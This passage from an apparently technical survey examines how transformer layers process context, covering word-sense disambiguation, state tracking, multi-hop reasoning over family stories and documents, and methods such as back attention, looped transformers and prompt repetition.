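Back-patching, which Biran and colleagues tried on stored facts, is a more direct test. Copying the state at "bank" from a deep layer into a shallow one puts the finished interpretation in place before the window opens. If the hypothesis is right, this should correct the answer.

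A patch is even more likely to correct the answer by chance on a yes-or-no question than on one about a singer's spouse. If the model wrongly answers "yes", any patch that changes the answer to "no" corrects it, whether or not the patch carries the river meaning of "bank". A suitable control would be to copy in the state at "bank" from a sentence about withdrawing cash. If the original patch works by supplying the river meaning, the control patch should leave the answer at "yes".

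The position of the cue offers another check. If the prompt says that John walked to the bank and mentions fishing only afterwards, the causal mask prevents the cue from ever reaching the token "bank". No layer at that token then holds a finished interpretation, so back-patching its state shouldn't help, and a later token has to combine the two words. A distractor before "bank", such as a mention of John's wages, might only delay the interpretation, in which case back-patching should still work.

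### How gradually a word settles

There may be no layer at which interpretation clearly finishes, although the hypothesis assumes there is one. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports the distance between the states of an ambiguous word in two contexts, such as "bank" in a sentence about savings and in one about a river. In GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, the two states began to separate about 20% to 25% of the way through the layers. The distance then grew over many layers and ended at roughly five times its starting value. In a 42-layer model with the same proportions, the separation would begin at about layers 8 to 11.

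Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found a different pattern in the later layers. In GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the representations of the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, yet the models' next-word predictions differed most in the final layers. They conclude that the distinction is still present in late layers, but that measures such as cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, increasingly fail to detect it. The first result uses straight-line distance instead, so the choice of measure may explain the disagreement.

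Both results suggest that a token that attends to "bank" a quarter of the way through the layers gets little more than the word itself, while one that attends to it halfway through gets a fairly clear sense. Whether that is enough probably depends on how strongly the question favours the wrong sense, and "Can he make an ATM transaction?" favours it about as strongly as any question could.

Scott and colleagues also used activation patching to show that the late differences determine the output. This is compatible with a critical window because the output here is the next word. The state at a position feeds directly into the prediction made there, so a late difference can change that prediction without any other token attending to it. The result doesn't show that a late difference can change an answer several words later, which would depend on later tokens attending to it.

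### What a later look would change

If the race-conditions hypothesis is right, early aggregation causes these errors. The question's tokens take information from "bank" at a certain depth and don't return to it after its representation has improved. A model that returned to "bank" at layer 30 in the illustration would get the riverbank meaning and wouldn't fail in this way.

The task doesn't force a model to return to the context, though. Attending to "bank" once would be enough if the model did so after the word's meaning had been resolved. The model could also attend from the question's tokens directly to "fishing" and work out there what kind of bank it is. And attending to "bank" again later would not be late rereading in the full sense, because nothing the model has worked out changes where it attends. It only needs to attend to "bank" after the content at that token has been updated.

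Some models can read the context that late. Qwen3-8B copies names from the context in layers close to the top, and Llama-3-70B retrieves "coffee" about two thirds of the way up. But those tasks are complete once the word is retrieved. After a model has retrieved the fact that John is standing by a river, it still has to determine whether he'll find a cash machine there. If that takes ten layers, retrieving the fact at layer 38 of 42 is too late. The window may therefore close early for a good reason, and a model that reads later would also need enough layers left to use what it retrieves.

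### States that climb the stack

For Mozer and colleagues, "bank" is a small example of a general problem with transformers. Many tasks require a model to keep track of a state that changes as the text goes on. They write this as

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state after step $t$ and $x_t$ is the new input. In a shell game, the state is which cup hides the ball, and each input is a swap of two cups.

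Suppose that by layer 5, at the token describing the first swap, the model has worked out where the ball is. The token for the second swap can read this position in layer 6 at the earliest, so the position after the second swap is available only from layer 6 onward. The position after a third swap is available only from layer 7 onward, and so on until the model runs out of layers. Fan and colleagues found that small transformers ran out of layers in this way on programs that repeatedly update variables.

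The state becomes hard to use long before that point. In Mozer and colleagues' schematic for "bank", the model settles on the riverbank meaning in layer 6, so layers 1 to 6 of every later token can't use that interpretation (layer 6 is included because it reads the output of layer 5). If the model connects banks with ATMs in its lower layers, it does so using a representation of "bank" that is still ambiguous.

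The paper's example conversations are less convincing than its argument. In one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is asked what Fred should wear on his feet when he drives to the bank with his fishing pole. It advises against sandals "at a river bank". Asked next whether Fred will find an ATM at this bank, it replies that this is highly likely. But by then the model's own answer has added the words "river bank" to the conversation, where every layer can use them, including the lowest. The mistake therefore can't be explained by the interpretation being available only in the upper layers.

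Their other example has the same weakness. Gemini 3 in its fast mode, asked to think of a number, said that it was lower than 60, lower than 41 and then higher than 70, although its earlier replies were in the context. The thinking version chose 42 and then answered "lower" to a guess of 42, although they say the chosen number was still part of its input. These are failures to use the context, and a lack of depth doesn't obviously explain them. Mozer and colleagues also say that newer and more powerful models are much less prone to the error about the bank, but they still think it reveals a limit of the architecture.

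*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) provides better evidence. A model without recurrence, meaning one that carries no state forward from one part of the input to the next, used one attention layer for each swap in the game and lost track of the ball after about ten swaps. Running the whole model twice didn't solve this.

### Does the state have to climb?

The argument depends on the model applying the updates one at a time, which it often doesn't have to do. Two swaps of cups amount to one rearrangement, and the model can work out that rearrangement before it knows where the ball is. It can combine swaps into pairs in one layer, combine the pairs into fours in the next, and cover 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. Pointer doubling uses the same idea, but on links instead of updates. This works well for cups because the combined effect of many swaps is no harder to store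 than the effect of one. If an update could do something quite different in each of a million possible states, its combined effect with the next update would be much harder to write down in advance.

Mozer and colleagues discuss such shortcuts, using the example of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They reply that Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, which covers problems of this kind, shows only that a solution exists, and that training may not find it. That reply is only partly successful, because transformers can learn the pairing method for tracking rearrangements of five objects, a standard test of this ability known as $S_5$, according to *T^2MLR* (2026). The method takes $\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ layers for $N$ rearrangements. However, the model that lost the ball after ten swaps evidently hadn't learned the method.

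Results on telling odd strings from even ones also suggest that learning is a separate difficulty from depth. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a standard eight-layer transformer trained on strings of up to 40 bits stayed at chance on longer strings of up to 256 bits. Eight rounds of pairing are enough for 256 bits, so the model had enough layers, but what it had learned to do with them didn't carry over to longer strings.

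Mozer and colleagues also concede that a model can split a state into parts, such as the locations of two people, and update each without waiting for the other. It can also look at its entire input again, so it can often look something up instead of keeping track of it. They give the example of a signal that appears early in a sequence and matters only much later. This was hard for the recurrent networks of the 1990s, which had to hold on to the signal throughout, but it is trivial for a transformer, which can fetch the signal when needed. They count among these strategies the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found in stories about beliefs.

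Looking something up works as a substitute only if some token in the context holds the answer, as "coffee" does. A prompt that lists ten cup swaps doesn't state which cup the ball ends up under, so the model can reread the swaps but still has to combine them.

### Carrying the state back down

Models that write out their reasoning already have one remedy, since every layer can use a written word. Mozer and colleagues call this remedy "a cop out" for something as routine as the meaning of "bank". People resolve such ambiguities without noticing, and spelling them out uses computation and space in the context.

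They prefer recurrence that passes information from deep layers at one token to shallow layers at the next. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), for example, mixes the top layer's state into the next input. They consider looped models, which run the same layers several times, insufficient because each update must still happen at a greater depth than the last. But that objection concerns sequences of unlimited length. The question about John has only two steps, so a second run through the layers might well be enough.

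True recurrence makes training harder because the model must compute each state before the next, whereas a standard transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once. Mozer and colleagues suggest pretraining in the standard way and adding recurrence later, or passing the state along only once per chunk of text, perhaps a sentence. They also mention improved state-space models, which pass a state along within each layer. Some versions can track more than a standard transformer can and still train in parallel.

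Updating once per chunk seems to work only for some tasks. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, feeding the state back every four tokens instead of every token kept accuracy at 99% on telling odd from even strings of 64 bits, but lowered it from 100% to 20% on sequences of 64 rearrangements of five objects. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that recurrence helped models follow longer sequences than they had trained on only when the operations and positions were represented in a suitable way. Even then, performance approached chance on much longer sequences.

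## Family stories and questions over several documents

A model can combine family relations in advance, much as it can combine swaps of cups, because a son's brother is also a son and a father's mother is a grandmother, whoever the people are. Curth and colleagues used short family stories to test whether transformers use more of their layers when a question has more hops, a pattern they call adaptive depth use. Later layers that seem to do little on average might still do more on harder questions, though Hu and colleagues had found no sign of this.

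### Stories with two to ten relations

The stories come from CLUTRR, a program that generates three-generation families and describes them one relation at a time. In one of the shortest stories, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the next word should be "daughter". A ten-hop story has ten such sentences before the last one. Curth and colleagues allowed only 14 possible answers, each a single token, so the model has to find the answer in one forward pass.

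They used the simplest version of the program, which adds no distracting facts. Every sentence therefore belongs to the chain, and the model never needs an intermediate result to choose which sentence to read. It could collect all the relations at once and combine them afterwards, as Llama-3-8B does with the numbers in a sum. The last sentence also reveals that Elizabeth is a sister, so only seven of the 14 words can be right. The stories can test whether longer chains take more layers, but they don't force a model to return to the context.

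### When the answer becomes readable

Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to the final position in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. They used models with up to 14 billion parameters and 100 stories of each length. In every model, family words became highly probable around two thirds of the way through the layers. This happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models.

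In almost all the models, the probability of family words dipped again in the last few layers. Phi-4-Reasoning got up to 50% of the ten-hop stories right in its middle layers but only 10% at the end, where it often predicted a blank to fill in instead. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because the prompt format differed from the one it was trained on. Scores based only on the final output can therefore miss a correct answer from earlier layers.

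In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, it began to rise at about the same layer for every length, and these models did poorly overall.

The delay in larger models is consistent with adaptive depth use, but the logit lens can't show what the extra layers do. They might combine relations at the final position, retrieve something from the story, or add little until the relations have been combined at earlier tokens. The answer to a long story might also start with a weaker signal and take more layers to overtake the other words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a similar difference within single questions. On multiple-choice exams and sentiment tests, models identified the valid options in early layers and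 chose between them in deeper ones. That result also comes from reading out predictions, so it can't show what the layers do either.

Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed such differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged their measurements over many tokens. To check, Curth and colleagues applied some of Hu and colleagues' measurements to the family stories. In pretrained models, the differences between short and long stories were small and varied from one model family to another. That supports their explanation, since the logit lens did show a difference on the same stories.

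### Changing one relation

To see when information moves between tokens, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story. Suppose Ben is Abe's brother, Carl is Ben's brother and Dan is Carl's brother, which makes Dan Abe's brother. If the second sentence makes Carl Ben's father instead, Dan becomes Abe's uncle. The researchers ran the changed story, restored the original state at one token in one layer, and measured how far the model returned to its original answer:

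$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the new one. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the original preference. They used about 30 stories per setting and kept only those in which the change altered the model's answer, whether or not either answer was correct.

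Restoring the relation word works until its information has spread to other tokens, while restoring the final position works once that position has collected the relation. In longer stories, restoring the relation word generally stopped working at a lower layer, especially for relations in the middle of the chain. Curth and colleagues conclude that pretrained models start mixing information across tokens earlier when the chain is longer.

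However, the causal mask prevents the state at "brother" in the second sentence from depending on how many sentences follow, so a longer chain can't make the model begin earlier at that point. A longer story contains more later tokens that can copy the relation in a low layer, and restoring the original word doesn't change those copies. That alone could explain why the patch stops working earlier.

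The final position has access to the whole story, so its processing could adapt to the length. In stories that originally contained only siblings, it began collecting relations earlier, on average, when the chain was longer. Curth and colleagues did not find this in stories with the full range of relations, so it may be specific to chains of siblings.

This kind of patching also can't show whether late rereading happens. If restoring the relation word still works at layer 20, information about the relation may not have moved from that word to other positions yet, or the final position may read it directly in a later layer. Curth and colleagues point out this ambiguity. Blocking attention from the final position to the relation words in the upper layers would help resolve it.

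### Joining relations before the question

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models for 20 passes through 1,000 stories, training them to predict only the answer word. In one version, they used LoRA, the method behind the small edit to Qwen3-8B, to adjust only the attention sublayers. In the other, they fine-tuned all the weights. They renamed everyone "Person1", "Person2" and so on, because the program reuses families and a model could otherwise memorise who is related to whom.

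All the models learned to solve stories of the trained lengths, including stories with combinations of relations they hadn't seen. The table compares the two methods for models trained on two to ten hops. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stories of 11 to 15 hops | no loss of accuracy | accuracy fell |
| Layer where the answer becomes readable | similar for all lengths | later for longer stories |
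| Layers that mix relations across tokens | about the same range as before training | many more |
| GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text (15.6 before training) | 15.7 | over 1,000 |

After training, the models combined relations before they reached the question. Patching showed that information about early relations moved into later relation words and some of the tokens between them. In one five-hop story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, and Jim is Gregory's son. By the end of the third sentence, a model could record that Jim is Kenneth's grandson, then update this as it reads about Jim's brothers.

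This is a trained example of the route through the token "Cy". The route is unusually easy in these stories because the question is always about the two people at the ends of the chain, so the model needs to keep only one running result.

The fully fine-tuned models sent more information through the intermediate relation words than the models trained with LoRA did, and they used tokens at all depths. The LoRA models kept an early stage in which tokens don't exchange information about the relations. In the fully fine-tuned models, the final position generally received the last relation first and the first relation last. The first relation also arrived substantially later in the LoRA models, but the order was less clear.

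If each sentence passes a running result to the next, we would expect this order, because information about the first relation has to pass through the most sentences. But the same order could arise if the final position starts with the last sentence and works backwards, which would involve rereading the context in later layers. The information found at intermediate relation words favours the first explanation, though it doesn't rule out some lookups from the final position.

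With both methods, the models began mixing earlier and finished later on longer chains. The later finish is better evidence of adaptive depth use, because it occurs at a position whose context includes the whole story. The fully fine-tuned models also used fewer layers for siblings than for fathers or uncles. Adding a brother to the chain usually leaves the answer unchanged, so some of the difference in depth seems to reflect what each relation requires and not just the number of sentences.

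Curth and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning failed on longer stories because the models already used their full depth on the lengths they had trained on. Overfitting is another plausible explanation, since full fine-tuning changed every weight using only 1,000 stories and destroyed the models' general language ability. LoRA's success may be less impressive than it looks, because a three-generation family can fill a 15-hop story only with many siblings, and Curth and colleagues note that such stories may contain shortcuts. LoRA also did not always preserve general ability, raising the perplexity of Pythia 410M from 14.6 to 137.3.

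### Two documents among eighteen

Questions over several documents add the distractors that these family stories lack. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 18 documents, two of which contained the evidence. One question asks which county contains the birthplace of the racing driver Lloyd Dane. One document reports that he came from Eldon, Missouri, and another that Eldon is in Miller County.

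Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue. When the two documents needed for each answer were in the same third of the list, the distance between them made little difference to accuracy, but moving both to another third often did. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly when both were in the first third, 18.7% when both were in the middle third, and 21.5% when one was in each.

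Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest-link effect, because accuracy falls below the average for the two positions, 24.2%, towards that for the worse one. Some of this would occur in any task that requires two pieces of evidence. If the model found each document independently, with a chance that depended only on its third of the list, the expected score for the split would be

$$\sqrt{0.297 \times 0.187} \approx 23.6\%$$

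The observed score is about two points lower, so there may be an additional penalty, but accuracy doesn't fall all the way to the weaker level.

Their results on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of two-hop questions, suggest a different explanation for the advantage of the first third. The columns show where the two relevant documents were in the list.

| Model | 1 and another of the first six | 1 and 7 | 4 and 10 | 6 and 12 | 7 and another of the middle six |
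|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 34% | 27% | 25% | 25% |
| Ministral-8B | 40% | 37% | 30% | 28% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 26% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42% | 40% | 36% | 35% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 38% | 33% | 31% | 31% |

On the compositional questions in the set, Zhang and colleagues describe accuracy as relatively stable across the split placements, but it falls by 6 to 10 points between the second and fourth columns of scores. Splitting the evidence lowers accuracy only slightly if one document is first in the list. The tests with both documents in the first third always included document 1, so much of that third's advantage may come from that position. On MuSiQue, by contrast, they report that accuracy stayed flat across the split placements.

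### Finding the evidence or combining it

Models may fail because they overlook a document or because they can't combine the facts. To separate these failures, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction identifying the two relevant documents by number. The instruction raised accuracy on MuSiQue for every model and placement, by 1.7 to 12.2 percentage points. They conclude that position hurts performance mainly because models don't recognise the evidence.

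Llama-3.1-8B averaged 23.3% accuracy without the instruction and about 10 points more with it. When the prompt contained only the two relevant documents, accuracy was 40.5%, so the instruction recovered more than half of the 17 points lost to distractors. But even without distractors, the model got almost 60% of the questions wrong. Some of these errors were due to strict scoring, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that more lenient scoring would add 8 to 15 points. Even with a 15-point gain, about 45% of the model's answers would be wrong. Failure to recognise the evidence therefore explains much of the loss from distractors but not most of the model's mistakes.

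The score with only the relevant documents isn't a reliable upper limit either. On three-hop questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.2% with only those documents, but 18.2% with distractors and the instruction when two of the relevant documents were in the first third and one was in the middle.

In a linked question, recognising that the second document is relevant can depend on the first hop. The document about Eldon matters only because Lloyd Dane came from there. If the instruction names both documents, the model doesn't have to use Eldon to find the second one. Some of the failures that Zhang and colleagues attribute to recognition could therefore be failures to follow the link, including cases where later layers fail to reread the context.

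Naming one correct document and one wrong one in the instruction also helped. When the evidence in 2WikiMultiHopQA was split between the first and middle thirds of the context, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.5% to 33.1%. Naming both correct documents raised it to 37.6%. If naming only the second hop's document helped much more than naming only the first hop's, the model would more likely be having trouble following the link between the documents.

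Naming two wrong documents reduced accuracy on MuSiQue but had little effect on NeoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about invented news events. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the questions, because a model can find two dates in the news separately but has to find Eldon before it can find Eldon's county. Yet one of their NeoQA examples requires a model to identify a speaker in one article and then find what she said in another. They also acknowledge that NeoQA's answer options may help models find the evidence, whatever the structure of the question.

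The MuSiQue experiment doesn't force late rereading, because the prompt puts the question before the documents, so the model can mark Eldon as relevant while processing them. The models can also write more than the answer. Without a misleading instruction, Llama-3.1-8B's responses averaged about 331 characters, long enough to name Eldon first and look up the county in a later forward pass.

### Which layers attend to which document

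Zhang and colleagues also measured how the instruction changed attention in Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over 100 examples, attention shifted towards the two named documents, mostly in the deep layers. They favoured examples in which the instruction had corrected a wrong answer. The shift suggests that deep layers still attend to the evidence, but the instruction gives the document numbers from the start, so the model does not need an intermediate result to direct that attention.

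An experiment on single pieces of evidence gives causal support for the idea that models read ordinary prose in fairly late layers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed a fact in a prompt and studied the words in the answer that depended on it. They then weakened the internal state carried from layer to layer at three depths. In Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this had almost no effect a quarter of the way up, began to have an effect halfway up, and had a clear effect in all three models at three quarters. Much of the evidence therefore seems to become important to the answer in the second half of the layers. The models could still be reading the evidence only once, without an earlier result to guide them.

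Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionRetriever*, came closer to observing two lookups in order. They split MuSiQue questions into hops and, at each layer, ranked the paragraphs by how strongly the question's tokens attended to them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the paragraph for the first hop tended to rank higher in earlier layers, while the paragraphs for dependent hops ranked higher in later layers. The best rankings of the relevant paragraphs came mostly from layers in the second half of the model.

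Late rereading would produce this pattern, but so could simple matching. The paragraph about Lloyd Dane contains his name, which also appears in the question, so an early layer can find it by comparing words. The wording of the paragraph about Eldon overlaps less obviously with the question, so finding it may require the more abstract representations of later layers, even if the model never uses the first hop. Replacing Eldon in the first paragraph with another town described in the prompt would distinguish these explanations. If the first hop directs the later layers, their attention should move to the paragraph about the other town.

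## Ways of giving a model a second pass over the context

If "Bea" reaches the final position after the layers that could look up her boss, running those layers again should help. But a second pass also gives the model more computation in general, which might correct an answer even if the model reads nothing new. To separate these effects, an experiment needs a control that adds the same computation without the same access to the context or to earlier results, and few studies include one.

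Researchers have tried four methods, which differ in what they make available to the lower layers.

| Method | What the model can newly read | Extra layers |
|---|---|---|
| Back attention | lower layers can read upper-layer states at other positions | one rerun |
| Looping | lower layers receive the upper layers' output at every token | one set per loop |
| Repeating the prompt | tokens in the second copy can read the whole first copy | none |
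| Written reasoning | each written word enters the next pass at the first layer | one full pass per word |

### Back attention

Back-patching moves a state to an earlier layer at a single position, and the experimenter has to search for layers that work. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) instead lets the model learn which states to move and from which positions.

They began with failures on questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where both facts come from the weights. On 568 questions of this kind about people, Llama 2 7B gave the right person (here Leopold) 52.3% of the time. It gave the bridge entity (here Mozart's mother, Maria) 42.4% of the time, and the spouse of the person named in the question (here Mozart's wife) the remaining 5.3%.

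Yu and colleagues traced how much each position and layer contributes to the answer. The state at "mother" had more influence when the model wrongly named the bridge than when it answered correctly. Because of the causal mask, that state is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", where the next word should be "Maria", so its upper layers already favour "Maria". When the final position reads this state at about layer 28, only layers 28 to 31 remain to combine Maria with "spouse", and "Maria" is promoted more strongly than "Leopold". This partly agrees with Biran and colleagues, but here the bridge also competes with the answer.

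Back attention works in three steps.

- The model runs normally and keeps the states from all layers and positions.
- A lower layer forms queries from its own states and matches them with keys from the higher layers.
- The model adds what this retrieves to the lower layer's input and runs the layers above it again.

The formula is that of ordinary attention, except that the queries come from the lower-layer states $h_s$ and the keys and values from the higher-layer states $h_t$:

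$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{h_s W_Q\,(h_t W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) h_t W_V W_O$$

Yu and colleagues first trained small models to add two or three numbers below 100. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy and a two-layer one reached 92.5%. A one-layer transformer with back attention reached 93.8% and had 56.7% as many parameters as the two-layer model. But back attention makes the single layer run twice, so the model performs as many sequential steps as the two-layer model. Running the layer twice without back attention would show how much of the gain comes from the added depth. Addition also doesn't require the model to go back to the prompt a second time.

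They then added back attention at layer 6 of five pretrained models. The table gives accuracy before and after training it.

| Model | One-digit arithmetic | SVAMP | MultiArith | Two-hop facts | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.7 → 97.0 | 55.7 → 69.3 | 21.1 → 88.9 | 11.5 → 47.8 | 65.1 → 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 → 98.5 | 56.0 → 70.7 | 30.0 → 86.2 | 8.8 → 42.7 | 65.4 → 87.0 |
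| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.3 → 92.9 | 44.3 → 62.0 | 15.0 → 52.8 | 6.5 → 37.0 | 62.0 → 86.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.9 → 87.4 | 63.0 → 71.7 | 26.1 → 47.2 | 8.8 → 40.1 | 71.5 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.0 → 98.2 | 81.7 → 83.0 | 82.8 → 87.9 | 3.9 → 34.6 | 71.2 → 91.4 |

SVAMP and MultiArith contain short arithmetic stories, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that combine several facts. The gains range from 1.3 to 67.8 percentage points, but the comparison isn't fair because the first figure in each cell comes from a model with no training on the task and the second comes from one with newly trained parts. Some of the improvement may just come from practice with the questions or the answer format. Jin and colleagues' small LoRA edit also raised multi-hop accuracy, without a second pass.

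For the question about Mozart, the final position at layer 6 attended mainly to the states at "mother" from layers 27 to 30. That is the retrieval Yu and colleagues had intended, but it is one example and shows only attention weights. Blocking back attention to "mother" while still rerunning the layers would test whether the gain depends on this retrieval.

### Running the same layers in a loop

A looped transformer sends the output of its last layer back into its first and runs the same layers again. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped and ordinary models on Sanford and colleagues' letter-hopping task, using strings of 256 tokens. With four possible letters, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

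| Different layers | Times run | 16 hops | 32 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 97.2% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Running one layer six times works about as well as using six different layers, which together have six times the parameters. Saunshi and colleagues found the same on symbolic arithmetic problems, where the prompt lists variables defined in terms of one another. One layer scored 24.5%, and running it eight times raised the score to 73.2%, which matched an eight-layer model.

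These results show that the shallow models needed more depth, but not how the added depth helps. Each loop contains both attention and MLP sublayers, so the model could be rereading the prompt or further processing information it has already collected.

In principle, looping can help even if the model doesn't read the context again. In a proof from Xu and Sato (2025), *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, attention copies all the inputs to every position, and looped feed-forward layers then do the computation in place. The proof requires vectors large enough to hold the whole input and a fixed set of operations stored in the weights. In the question about Ann, however, the prompt determines which fact leads to which.

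### Whether each loop reads the prompt

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) listed the links of a 16-node ring in the prompt, in random order, and asked which node lies a given number of steps from a starting node. A model that ran four layers eight times learned the task in all five training runs. A 32-layer model trained in the same way never learned it, but with a lower learning rate it succeeded in four of five runs. Part of the advantage of looping is therefore that it makes the method easier to learn, which is separate from how often the model can read the prompt.

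In most of the successful looped models, the nodes along the path became readable in order at the end of the prompt, about one per loop. A model with only four loops did several hops in each. By contrast, when the 32-layer model trained at the lower rate was given four-hop questions, no node beyond the start was readable at the end of the prompt for the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer then became readable between layers 26 and 30.

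To test whether later loops use these nodes, Sesodia and colleagues copied the states at the end of the prompt between two questions about the same ring with different starting nodes. The model then finished the walk for the question the copied state came from. In two of three training runs, it did so every time when they copied the state after the second loop or later. But the state might already contain information about the rest of the ring by the end of the second loop.

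A stricter test copies the state from a prompt with a different ring. If later loops look up links in the current prompt, the answer should combine the first hops on the earlier prompt's ring with the remaining hops on the current prompt's ring. Only one of five training runs showed this. The other four don't rule out rereading, since the copied state might identify the next link by its place in the list, and that place holds a different link in the current prompt.

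Better evidence comes from Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) gave the model prompts in which people pass a letter to one another and asked who has the letter after a given number of transfers. They fine-tuned the model on up to four transfers, then froze it and trained a linear layer to adjust its states before the second, third and fourth loops. The model answered 251 of 256 eight-transfer questions correctly with this adjustment and none without it.

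Wu, Hu and Zhang's central test used pairs of prompts. In one prompt, for example, seven transfers bring the letter to Cal, who gives it to Dora. In the other, Cal gives the letter to Eve, but the question follows a separate chain that ends with Bob. The researchers recorded where 16 heads attended in the fourth loop on the first prompt and imposed that attention on the second, leaving the second prompt's content unchanged. The model answered "Eve" in 71.1% of cases. When they copied the heads' output instead, the model answered "Dora" in 93.8%.

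"Eve" answers neither question, so the fourth loop must have retrieved the name from the second prompt, at the place that the earlier transfers in the first prompt had determined. This late rereading also accounts for most of the gain from the adjustment. When Wu, Hu and Zhang imposed only the adjusted run's attention on the unadjusted model, it answered 248 of the 256 questions correctly. It scored zero with attention from an unrelated prompt or from the wrong loop. The results come from a fine-tuned model with an added layer, so the original Ouro may not reread this way on its own.

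### The same computation without feedback

In *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose among given answers and ran several controls for extra computation. Most of the controls used Von, which has 28 layers and 395 million parameters. Von has no causal mask within the question and the story, so every token there can attend to every other.

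In the main task, a story describes where objects are relative to one another, and the question asks how two of them are related. The models were trained on stories of up to five statements. Berghaus and colleagues then tested them on stories of six to ten statements, with a middle block of nine layers running four times.

| Version of Von | Accuracy on longer stories |
|---|---|
| One pass | 70.6% |
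| One pass, six times as much training | 74.9% |
| Trained with one pass, looped only in the test | 70.7% |
| New layers for each pass, 726 million parameters | 84.3% |
| Trained with the loop | 85.7% |

New layers help almost as much as looping the block, so sharing weights isn't essential. In another control, the model ran each layer four times before going on to the next. This takes as much computation as looping the block, and each repetition attends to the story, but it raised accuracy on development data by only 1.5 points, compared with 8.7 for the loop. More computation and attention were therefore not enough for the full gain, which also required lower layers to receive what higher layers had computed.

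Berghaus and colleagues then restricted which tokens each pass could update. Updating only the story's statements on the relevant chain worked about as well as updating all of its statements, while updating only the distractors barely helped. The model also did no worse when it finished all four passes over the story and question before starting on the answer options. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from statements combining their information, as on the route through the token "Cy". The options don't have to return to the story with an intermediate result. These interventions used a single training run of Von.

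The loop extended Von's reach, the length at which accuracy falls halfway to chance, from 6.4 to 9.6 statements on chains without distractors. It helped three causal Qwen3 models less, adding 0.3 to 1.5 statements. Adding five irrelevant statements lowered accuracy for Von and two similar models by 16 to 19 points with one pass, but by only 3 to 4 with the loop. For the Qwen3 models, accuracy fell by 19 to 23 points either way. The causal mask is a plausible reason for the difference, since it prevents early statements from using later ones however often the layers run, but the two groups also differ in training and input format.

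### Looping back to the weights

A loop can also give a model another chance to use its stored facts. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, the prompt gives only a starting entity and a list of relations. Longer chains of relations took more loops to reach 80% accuracy.

| Loops during training | Loops needed for 6 hops | Loops needed for 12 hops |
|---|---|---|
| always six | 4 | 6 |
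| varied | 2 | 5 |

The second model had also trained on longer chains. When the researchers compared the two methods at the same stage of training, varying the number of loops reduced the loops needed by at most one on short chains and increased them by up to one on the longest.

They also replaced the part of the state that identifies the current bridge entity. On ten-hop questions, a replacement in any of loops 2 to 5 changed the answer to the one the new entity leads to in 79% to 97% of cases. If the replacement came from a different chain that had reached the same entity, the answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time. Later loops therefore depend on an intermediate result here too, but they use it to find facts in the weights, so a gain from looping can be evidence of rereading only if the facts are in the prompt.

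### Repeating the prompt

If a prompt appears twice, tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, including text from later in the prompt that the causal mask would otherwise hide. If both facts and the question about Ann are repeated, the second "Cy" can attend to the question in the first copy, so the model can mark that "Cy" as the answer, as it could if the question came first.

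Repeating the prompt can help with problems caused by the order of the text, but it doesn't give the lower layers access to results from the upper ones. Both copies go through the same layers in parallel, so if "Bea" becomes available at layer 20 in the first copy, the second copy can't use that result before layer 21.

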